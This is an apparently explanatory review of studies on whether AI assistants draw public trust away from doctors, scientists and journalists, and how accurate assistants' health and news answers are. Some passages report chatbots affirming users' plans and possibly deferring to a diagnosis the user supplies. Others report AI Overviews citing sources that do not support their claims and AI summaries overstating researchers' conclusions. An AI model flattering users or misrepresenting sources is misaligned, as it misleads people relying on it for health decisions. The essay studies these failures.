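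This argument is conceptual, and Lack and colleagues did not test it, but they do cite relevant experiments. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI system that explained its advice. The explanations made the lay people more inclined to over-rely on the system, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it when it was wrong. Lack and colleagues also cite research suggesting that anything resembling an explanation can raise trust, even if its content is random. If so, showing an assistant's reasoning will most often mislead the people who most need an expert.

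Surveys suggest that people distinguish clear answers from reliable ones, at least when asked, rather than simply taking fluency for expertise. *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* (Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 514 Danes conducted in August and September 2024. While 41% agreed that generative AI delivers comprehensible information, only 14% agreed that it is reliable, and 9% that it prioritises users' well-being. Overall, 18% said they could trust it and 36% said they could not.

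But people who doubt chatbots in general may still believe the answer they get, just as people who distrust "the media" often believe the article they are reading. The Danish answers are also more than two years old, and the assistants have improved a lot since then.

### From distrust of people to trust in machines

If people who distrust human experts turn to assistants because machines seem neutral, assistants will displace experts most where experts are already least trusted. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this shift "deferred trust". They gave 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students 30 situations, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone, and asked whom they would turn to for guidance in each: a chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

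Students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. They mostly preferred the chatbot for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict each choice from students' backgrounds and how much they had said they trusted each option. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot.

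The study only weakly supports the idea of deferred trust. Its design makes a result like this likely even without any transfer of trust. Students had to pick one of five options, three of them human. Those who distrusted the three humans had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left, and students on average trusted voice assistants less than chatbots. A student could therefore choose the chatbot more often without trusting it more than their classmates did. None of the options was a scientist or a doctor, and 55 students from one university are far too few to settle a question about the public.

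*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that offers a better test. In it, 1,502 US adults read three short exchanges in which someone asked for health advice about eating eggs when you have high cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, or freezing your eggs to preserve fertility. The adviser was a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, depending on the participant's group.

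The researchers measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do." More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (*r* = 0.18) and the human nurse as slightly less trustworthy (*r* = −0.13). The researchers conclude that AI may redistribute trust in health advice instead of eroding it everywhere.

These correlations are small, and the analysis was exploratory. Scepticism accounts for about 3% of the variation in how competent people thought the AI nurse was. It had no significant relation to ratings of ChatGPT, the only one of the two AI advisers that people could use. The sceptics seem to have liked the idea of a specialised medical machine more than the general-purpose assistant on their phones. Since each participant rated only one adviser, the experiment cannot show that any sceptic would choose a machine over a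 nurse.

### Experts keep their lead

Across all participants, the human nurse in this experiment did better than either AI adviser on every measure. The table gives the averages. The last column combines ratings of whether the adviser was trustworthy, unbiased and likely to tell the whole story. Landrum and colleagues call this benevolence, but the items come closer to measuring integrity.

| Adviser | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | Adviser's competence (1–7) | Adviser's integrity (1–7) |
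|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 | 5.39 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 | 4.76 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 | 4.81 |

The nurse's lead over ChatGPT narrows as the questions get closer to action. It is 12% of the scale's range on competence, 8% on the credibility of the advice and 5% on whether the patient should follow it. The last two figures are based on average ratings from the questions on cholesterol and chest discomfort. The comparison is rough because people may use the three scales differently, but it suggests that someone can think a nurse clearly more competent than a chatbot and still be nearly as willing to act on the chatbot's advice.

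The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. In the cholesterol and chest discomfort exchanges, half the participants read advice that fitted common sense and half read accurate advice that went against it. The common-sense advice scored 0.34 points higher on credibility, about the same as the difference between the nurse and ChatGPT. This effect of common sense was larger for chest discomfort than for cholesterol. If people discount accurate but surprising advice from any source, experts and assistants will both struggle to correct them when common sense is wrong.

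People also rated a scientist as more trustworthy than a chatbot in a German experiment in February 2024. The 1,059 adults read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a professor or from a chatbot called ChatAI. On the Muenster inventory's items on expertise, integrity and benevolence, they rated the professor at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot at 5.11. They also found the information more credible when it came from the professor (5.38 against 4.96).

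The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to see the chatbot, which has no career or opinions to protect, as more objective. Participants instead rated the professor as more objective, and this difference accounted for most of the professor's lead in trustworthiness. Landrum and colleagues also expected people to find the AI advisers less politically biased than the nurse on egg freezing, but found no difference. In the earlier experiment on COVID conspiracy theories, participants rated a supposed human as more neutral than an AI. So most people apparently don't regard an assistant as the neutral party, although some sceptics may.

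The sunscreen experiment used a topic that few Germans feel strongly about. In both that experiment and the one with the nurse, participants read a finished exchange instead of asking their own questions. A real conversation might make an assistant more convincing, because users can raise their own worries. Both experiments also made the adviser's identity obvious, and Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not say who had given the advice. In ordinary use, people usually see an assistant's answer without an expert's answer to compare it with.

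*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how much they trusted information from six sources. Between 63% and 71% trusted AI chatbots at least somewhat on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, compared with 38% on personal relationships. Respondents trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and friends and family more than chatbots on every topic except climate change.

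The respondents came from an online panel, and 93% had used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that put the UK figure at 58%. Because regular users trusted chatbots more, the British public may trust experts over chatbots by a wider margin than the sample did.

However, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media on every topic. Journalists may therefore be at greater risk of displacement than scientists. The survey does not show that chatbots took trust from the press, which was trusted much less than researchers in the other polls too.

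### Relying on a source one trusts less

People do not always consult the source they trust most. Enock and Margetts suggest that they may choose a source they trust enough and can reach easily over a better one that is harder to reach. Someone might trust their doctor far more than a chatbot but see the doctor twice a year and ask the chatbot something every week. A survey of trust would rank the doctor first, even though most of the person's health questions went to the chatbot.

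It may already be common for people to rely on assistants in place of experts without transferring their trust. Use of chatbots for health rose sharply in the United States between 2024 and 2026, yet 69% of Americans in a June 2026 CNN poll, reported by ABC News, trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. Reliance can evidently shift a long way even when trust does not. Experts would then keep their good reputation but have less contact with the public.

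Trust and behaviour can also diverge. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the money with a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some chatted with another participant, and some had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

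Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92) and more rational (*d* = 0.98) than the human advisers. But those who had talked with ChatGPT gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked with a person and £30.40 for those who had talked with nobody. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of charities, so the experiment does not show that people prefer AI to experts. They also made less effort, writing about 65 words per conversation compared with ChatGPT's 525 and offering fewer facts and reasons. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Its high ratings may partly reflect thoroughness and agreement, neither of which makes an adviser reliable. Still, the comparison is quite realistic for the many people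 who ask a chatbot about their health and would otherwise have asked a friend who knows no more than they do.

The unchanged donations also offer only limited reassurance. When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups to give different sums. The statistical evidence that advice made no difference was only weak to moderate. How much to give to charity is also a matter of values, and people may be harder to sway on that than on whether a mole needs a biopsy. The experiment is good evidence that people can trust an adviser more without following it more, but it doesn't show how they would act on medical or scientific advice.

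### The "expertise recession"

Some commentators think AI assistants have already drawn trust away from human experts. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession"* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 15,428 people by the company Use.AI. In the survey, 53% said they use AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agree, and 46% said professional credentials carry less weight than they once did because AI lets people investigate claims for themselves. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* adds that 64% feel more confident challenging what professionals tell them.

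Use.AI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells an alternative to asking a professional and benefits from headlines about professionals losing authority. *How AI is fueling the expert without expertise economy*, its press release about its survey research, describes its product as a "universal AI assistant" that brings together the leading language models. TechSpot's article does not describe how Use.AI recruited its respondents or give the wording of its questions. If many respondents were the company's own users, the figures would be weak evidence about everyone else.

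These questions would not measure lost trust even with a perfect sample. A patient who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot may end up agreeing with the doctor more firmly. Someone who gives less weight to credentials may be giving more to arguments and track records, which Goldman also counts as good evidence. The questions cannot distinguish people who have stopped trusting reliable doctors from people who have stopped trusting bad ones, and only the first group's loss of trust would be inappropriate.

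The survey also asks people to remember how they used to feel and to work out what changed it, and people are not very good at either. According to Use.AI, 70% of 18- to 34-year-olds feel more comfortable disputing what professionals tell them because of AI, compared with 49% of people 45 or older. Younger people may always have been more willing to question professionals, and the survey has no earlier measurement that could rule this out.

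Ihor Herasymov, the company's chief executive, makes the more modest and more plausible claim that AI can help people ask better questions without making them qualified to judge the answers. This is a reason to worry that people will trust assistants too much, whether or not they trust their doctors less.

### Which comes first

Enock and Margetts found that the odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among people who used them at least weekly as among other people, depending on the topic. This is probably partly because using chatbots builds trust in them, and partly because people who already trust them use them more.

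A link between using AI and distrusting experts does not show that AI caused the distrust. Suppose a survey found that heavy users of chatbots trust doctors less than other people do. Chatbots might have lowered their trust, or these users might have turned to chatbots because a bad experience had already made them distrust doctors. People who cannot get an appointment might also both resent doctors and ask chatbots more, even if neither affected the other.

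To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions at intervals. Displacement would become more plausible if people who took up chatbots in one year trusted doctors less the next year than people who had started with the same level of trust but had not taken up chatbots. Deferred trust would become more plausible if trust usually fell before people took up chatbots. The Danish project surveyed people in 2023 and 2024 but recruited a new sample each time, so it cannot show how any individual's trust changed. None of the polls and experiments described here tracks both AI use and trust in experts in the same people over time, so the direction of cause remains unknown.

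## What happens to trust in an expert when an assistant disagrees

If AI displaces experts, trust should move from the expert to the AI when the two give someone different answers to the same question. In experiments so far, people often trusted the expert less, but they did not always trust the AI more.

In most of these experiments, the AI was a tool the expert used, not a chatbot the patient had asked at home. People may be more forgiving of an expert who openly has their work checked than of one whose mistakes they find themselves.

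### A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, tested this on 135 adults in the United States. Real doctors could not easily have given everyone the same consultation, so the researchers instructed a chatbot to play a doctor called Dr. Alex. Each participant talked with Dr. Alex about the stresses in their life, and Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

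When CareBot agreed with the doctor's recommendation, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and, in turn, trusted the doctor less. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who think machines are more accurate and objective than humans, according to Penn State's press release about the study, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026). That makes sense, because people have more reason to doubt a recommendation when they believe the source contradicting it is accurate.

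According to the press release, participants thought the doctor was lazy when the AI disagreed, but according to the paper's abstract, they thought so when it agreed. The abstract is the more direct account, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on this result.

According to the press release, the effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like, a little over half of the participants. The others may have felt they were watching one machine contradict another. Splitting 135 people this way leaves small groups, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

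An AI's agreement with an expert may not generally increase trust in that expert. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read an online profile of a doctor whose diagnoses agreed 90% of the time with either an AI system or human experts. Neither kind of agreement significantly raised the doctor's credibility overall, and agreement with the AI lowered it among people with little faith in machines. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* found that just mentioning a doctor's use of AI reduced trust in the doctor, although *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes the results of such experiments as inconsistent.

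### When the AI sees more danger than the expert

The direction of a disagreement between an AI and an expert can matter more than the fact that they disagree. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Participants read results from either a radiologist alone or a radiologist and an AI, then chose between another scan in six months and more imaging immediately.

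| What participants read | Agreement with the radiologist's advice (1–6) | Chose what the radiologist advised | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| AI advised less testing | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| AI advised more testing | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

The radiologist reported a 7 mm nodule with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months, both when working alone and when the AI advised more testing. The AI measured the nodule at 9 mm and put the risk at 5% to 15%. This disagreement lowered the radiologist's rating by 0.6 points and moved about 15% of participants towards immediate imaging.

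When the AI advised less testing, the radiologist's average rating did not change. But people who generally want as much treatment as possible rated the more cautious radiologist higher, while people who prefer to wait rated the radiologist lower.

Someone can reasonably choose the extra imaging after an AI's warning and still trust the radiologist, because missing a cancer is usually worse than having an unnecessary scan. Thinking less of the radiologist is harder to justify, because participants didn't know how accurate either the radiologist or the AI was and never learned which one was right. Madanay and colleagues worry that radiologists will order needless tests to avoid being judged this way.

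### When the expert makes a mistake and the AI corrects it

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied disagreements in which the AI was definitely right. The Colorado State University researchers had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human advisor, in a simulation made up of screenshots and messages. They randomly assigned each person to one of six versions.

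In three versions, the student picked valid courses. In the other three, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor missed it at first. The versions also differed in how the choice was checked. The advisor looked it up in a rule book without AI, asked an AI to verify it, or had an AI automatically monitor the conversation and flag problems. Every mistake was found before the end, so all participants received a correct schedule.

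Participants still had less trust in an advisor who had made a mistake. The mistake accounted for 13% of the variation in ratings of the advisor's expertise, compared with 6% for integrity and 4% for benevolence, as one would expect if people attributed the mistake to ignorance rather than bad faith. It also accounted for 15% of the variation in willingness to use the advisor again.

People who had watched the AI correct the advisor's mistake trusted the AI about as much as people who had seen no error. The correction seems to have deserved more credit, because an AI that approved everything would also have seemed right when there was no error to find. But participants had little to go on, since the AI was always right in this experiment, and they encountered it only once and saw no explanation of its corrections.

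How the AI became involved made no significant difference to trust in the advisor, the AI or the two as a team. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 4 to 7 times more likely if there was no difference between the AI that the advisor called in and the automatic AI than if there was one.

The experiment gave weaker evidence on whether AI softens the penalty for a mistake. On a seven-point scale, willingness to use the advisor again was 1.97 points lower after a mistake without AI, 1.21 points lower when the advisor called in the AI, and 0.61 points lower when the AI was automatic. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant, but each group had only 22 to 29 people. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction between mistakes and the form of AI involvement, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

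### The same design in a medical setting

A mistake in a course schedule is easily fixed, so people might react differently when their health is at stake. In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine they were patients and watch a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. The technician either made no mistakes or made and corrected two, such as losing sight of the vein. As before, the check came from a reference book, an AI the technician called in or an AI that ran automatically, and the final scan was always good.

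The researchers then combined these results with those from the advising experiment, for a total of 323 people. Mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. The effect size, measured as partial eta squared (roughly the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain), was 0.087 for expertise, 0.082 for willingness to use the expert again, 0.049 for integrity and 0.022 for benevolence. General trust fell from 79 to 68 on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no sign that the penalty differed between advising and medicine, though they could have missed a small difference.

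Mistakes had almost no effect on trust in the AI (0.001 or less on all three items), compared with effects of 0.047 to 0.070 on the same items about the expert. The researchers did not directly test whether mistakes affected trust in the expert more than trust in the AI. Still, neither experiment suggests that trust moves from an expert to the AI that corrects them.

How the AI became involved did matter in medicine, most clearly for ratings of the technician's expertise. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

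| How the expert's work was checked | Advising, no mistake | Advising, mistake | Ultrasound, no mistakes | Ultrasound, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference book | 6.38 | 5.37 | 4.78 | 4.43 |
| AI the expert called in | 6.13 | 5.20 | 5.41 | 4.57 |
| Automatic AI | 6.01 | 5.45 | 6.17 | 5.26 |

In the ultrasound study, participants thought technicians were more expert when an AI monitored them automatically than when they called in the AI or used a book. Some participants said calling in an AI suggested inexperience, while others thought it was conscientious. Perhaps consulting a book in the middle of a scan also looked bad, which would exaggerate the advantage of automatic AI over working without AI.

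People rated technicians who made two mistakes with automatic AI as more expert (5.26) than technicians who made none with a book (4.78). This gap could easily be chance, but if it is real, people judged expertise by the equipment and overlooked the mistakes.

The stakes may not explain the difference between advising and medicine. The ultrasound study also used a video instead of screenshots, a technician instead of an advisor, and two mistakes instead of one. No participant in either experiment faced real consequences.

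### Patients who check their doctors with chatbots

Real patients are already making these comparisons. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* cites a 2026 KFF poll in which 19% of US adults used AI to interpret lab results or medical tests. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia. Two-thirds had met patients who had looked up health information with AI, and most of those physicians said that it lengthened consultations. About 40% of all the physicians surveyed thought it was good for their relationship with patients. The survey circulated on social media, so its respondents may not be typical.

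Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about their symptoms. Most said the AI maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors, because it agreed with the doctor or because it explained what a hurried doctor had not. When the AI and the doctor differed on minor points, patients usually asked questions or saw another doctor. One patient with gum disease learned from a chatbot that irrigation might help. When a dentist recommended extracting the tooth the next day, the patient asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed.

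Many of the patients hid their use of AI because they feared seeming distrustful. A doctor who does not know what the chatbot said cannot explain why it is wrong or admit that it is right.

Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people and found that those who more often saw AI and doctors agree trusted doctors more (*r* = 0.44). Agreement may build trust, but people who trust doctors may also be more inclined to notice agreement. Everyone in the survey had seen a health professional within the past six months, so it missed anyone who had given up on doctors because of what a chatbot told them.

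The chatbot's agreement with the doctor is also weaker evidence than it looks if the patient tells the chatbot the diagnosis and asks whether it is correct, because the chatbot may go along with the doctor, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

Patients react in different ways when a chatbot contradicts their doctor. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that they weighed conflicting advice and sometimes challenged the doctor. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, psychiatrists in South Korea report that chatbots that contradicted them sometimes undermined their authority and patients' adherence to treatment. By contrast, patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* trusted the chatbot less when it contradicted their physician.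 Perhaps seriously ill patients under close care are more likely to side with their doctors. This evidence comes from small interview and diary studies or doctors' recollections, and none of the studies systematically recorded whether the doctor or the chatbot was right.

### When it is appropriate to trust the expert less

Sometimes the assistant is right and the expert is wrong. Ding and Wang interviewed a patient with radiating pain, which a chatbot had suggested could be shingles. A doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The patient came to trust the first doctor less. This was fair if that doctor had overlooked shingles, although ruling out a breast problem may still have been sensible.

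The assistant is sometimes wrong. According to Scientific American, a 75-year-old man in Seattle died of a treatable leukaemia after reportedly refusing treatment. AI-generated evidence had wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication.

Trusting the expert less after any disagreement would have helped the patient with shingles and harmed the man with leukaemia. Neither could tell from the disagreement alone whether the expert was right.

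How often the rule helps depends on how reliable the assistant is. Suppose a doctor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 90% right, and that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the doctor's.

| Assistant's accuracy | Disagreements | Doctor is right | Assistant is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 95 |

With the 80% assistant, a patient who always sides with the assistant avoids 80 of the doctor's errors but rejects 180 correct answers. With the 95% assistant, the same habit does more good than harm, but the patient still rejects 45 correct answers.

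A disagreement should also lower the patient's confidence in the doctor's answer much more than their trust in the doctor. With the 80% assistant, the doctor is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, so confidence in the answer should fall from 90% to 69%. Suppose the patient thinks the doctor is equally likely to be a strong one, who is right 95% of the time, or a weaker one, who is right 85% of the time. The assistant would disagree with the strong doctor on 23% of questions and with the weaker one on 29%. One disagreement is therefore only slight evidence that the doctor is the weaker one, and the patient's estimate of the doctor's reliability should fall only from 90% to 89.4%.

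Once the patient learns who was right, the estimate should change again, falling to 87.5% if the doctor was wrong or rising to 90.3% if the doctor was right. A patient who instead subtracts 2.5 points after every disagreement will have the correct estimate if the doctor was wrong, but one that is 2.8 points too low if the doctor was right. After ten disagreements, this patient would put the doctor's reliability at 65%, even if the doctor had been right every time.

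By this reasoning, participants in the Colorado State experiments were right to trust the expert somewhat less, because they had seen a real mistake. Those in the Penn State and radiology experiments had much less reason to, since they never learned who was right. All of them were judging a stranger after one meeting, whereas someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has much more evidence and should change their mind less.

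Patients often don't find out who was right, so they have to judge by the reasons each side gives. Even doctors find this hard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

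A supporting citation made the physicians more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. They adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted incorrect advice less often (35%, down from 92%). Patients know less medicine than these physicians, so they are probably at least as easily misled by a citation.

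## How much trust assistants deserve, and whether users can tell

A patient who sides with an assistant against a doctor gains or loses depending on how accurate the assistant is, and the same goes for a public that moves its trust from experts to chatbots. Researchers have tested assistants many times and found failure rates from under 5% to 90%. Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the newest tests are the best place to start.

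### Assistants in 2026

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares doctors with AI models on 150 primary care cases. The doctors were rated poor or very poor on 20.7% of the cases. The general-purpose models did better, with 4.7% for Anthropic's Opus, 5.3% for the Chinese model Kimi, 6.7% for OpenAI's GPT and 14.0% for Google's Gemini. On choosing the first treatment, Opus scored 86.6 out of 100, Gemini 62.9 and the doctors 61.2. The study centres on a specialised clinical system called Doctorina, which did about as well as Opus.

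Google's AI Overviews, which people often read without choosing to consult an AI, look much less impressive. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in mid-September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. A scheme might award 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or deduct 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. On a sample of earlier answers, it had agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

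The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. An overview can lose points by leaving something out as well as by stating something false, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46% of what the overviews stated was false. The average overview had under 300 words to satisfy about a dozen criteria. More worryingly, on questions where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained such a claim.

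Chatbots also did better than search summaries in a test of news questions. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots clearly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than ordinary search results to fail completely, even though NPR passed a page of results if it had a single relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

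Accuracy also varies between assistants on narrow medical questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports 11 answers from each of four assistants about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. No answer contained potentially harmful advice. Eleven answers per assistant are too few to establish an exact ranking.

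For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented old information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services and found that the quality of their answers varied extremely widely. Users who get one good answer from an assistant may therefore be too confident about the next.

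### Why the failure rates differ

The most quoted figures are older and come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and 271 of their journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

An audit of chatbots' health answers, published in *BMJ Open*, drew similar headlines in April 2026. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and that experts in each field rated the answers. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a third audit, by the company Forum AI. The table lists these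 audits alongside two of the newer tests.

| Test | Assistants | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* audit, in HealthDay | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Health topics prone to misinformation | Somewhat or highly problematic | 49.6% |
| EBU | Four free assistants, May to June 2025 | News questions from the public | At least one significant issue | 45% |
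| Forum AI, in News Times | Four chatbots, published May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NPR | Six chatbots, July 2026 | State propaganda | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* | Four general-purpose models, published September 2026 | Primary care cases | Poor or very poor verdict | 4.7% to 14.0% |

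It would be a mistake to read the table as a record of progress, because the tests differ in almost everything else as well.

The reported failure rate depends heavily on what the judges count as a failure. The EBU study's headline figure was 45%, but it would have been 20% if the broadcasters had counted only significant problems with accuracy, and 81% if they had included minor issues. Significant problems with sourcing, such as a cited page that did not support the claim, affected 31% of answers. Forum AI's figure for elections rises from nearly 36% to 90% when bias and poor choice of sources also count as failures. The *BMJ Open* figure drops to 19.6% if only the highly problematic answers are counted.

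The journalists who judged the answers may also have been strict, because assistants compete with public broadcasters for readers, which the EBU complains about in its report. But the journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer, and project teams checked the significant issues they reported. Some of the sourcing problems may come from the prompts, which asked assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

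The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Assistants did badly on developing stories. Three named Francis as the current pope more than a month after he died, one in an answer that also gave the date of his death. For "Is climate change getting better?", the question closest to science, 38% of answers had significant issues.

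Tiller and colleagues chose questions partly to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. That is a sensible way to find weak points, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get bad answers. Draelos and colleagues used questions that patients had posed, in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 21.6% and 43.2% of answers in that study were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe.

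The age of the models also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. Between the first round of the BBC's study in December 2024 and the second in mid-2025, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, while the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. But the second round also had fewer questions about breaking news, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

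Progress looked slower in a test by Cicek and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses. It was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and about 80% in 2025. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Much of the published evidence lags behind the technology. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag has been growing. Only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the testing took place, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who takes such an abstract at face value may distrust today's assistants because of mistakes made by older models.

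Gringras and Salahshoor add that a newer model would not necessarily have done better on any particular test. Many people use whatever is free, so a test of free products is a better guide to how much the public should trust the answers it gets than a test of the most capable model.

Newer models are not better in every respect either. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals to see whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the researchers had. A summary might turn "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Some models did this in 26% to 73% of their summaries, and newer models tended to do it more. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human ones. An audit of names, dates and numbers would miss these errors, and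 so would most readers. They are also the errors most likely to misrepresent experts, because they credit them with confidence they did not express.

### References that do not support the answer

Agnoli and colleagues found that an assistant's references often don't let users trace a claim back to experts. Only an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements in AI Overviews had support from a page they cited. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its sources recommended. Factual claims without any citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

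The overviews also drew on weaker sources than Google's ordinary results. They cited fewer than half of the pages in the top five results, and relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on universities and government bodies. Among overviews on the riskiest group of questions, 17.6% had no sources, compared with 6.4% on the least risky.

Everyday searches would probably produce better results than these. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews on non-medical questions.

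Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. The model may have learned the correct answer in training but cited a page that doesn't contain it, or it may have accurately summarised a page that is wrong. A user who checks an overview against its sources, as the people who searched with Bing-Chat did, therefore learns little about whether to believe it.

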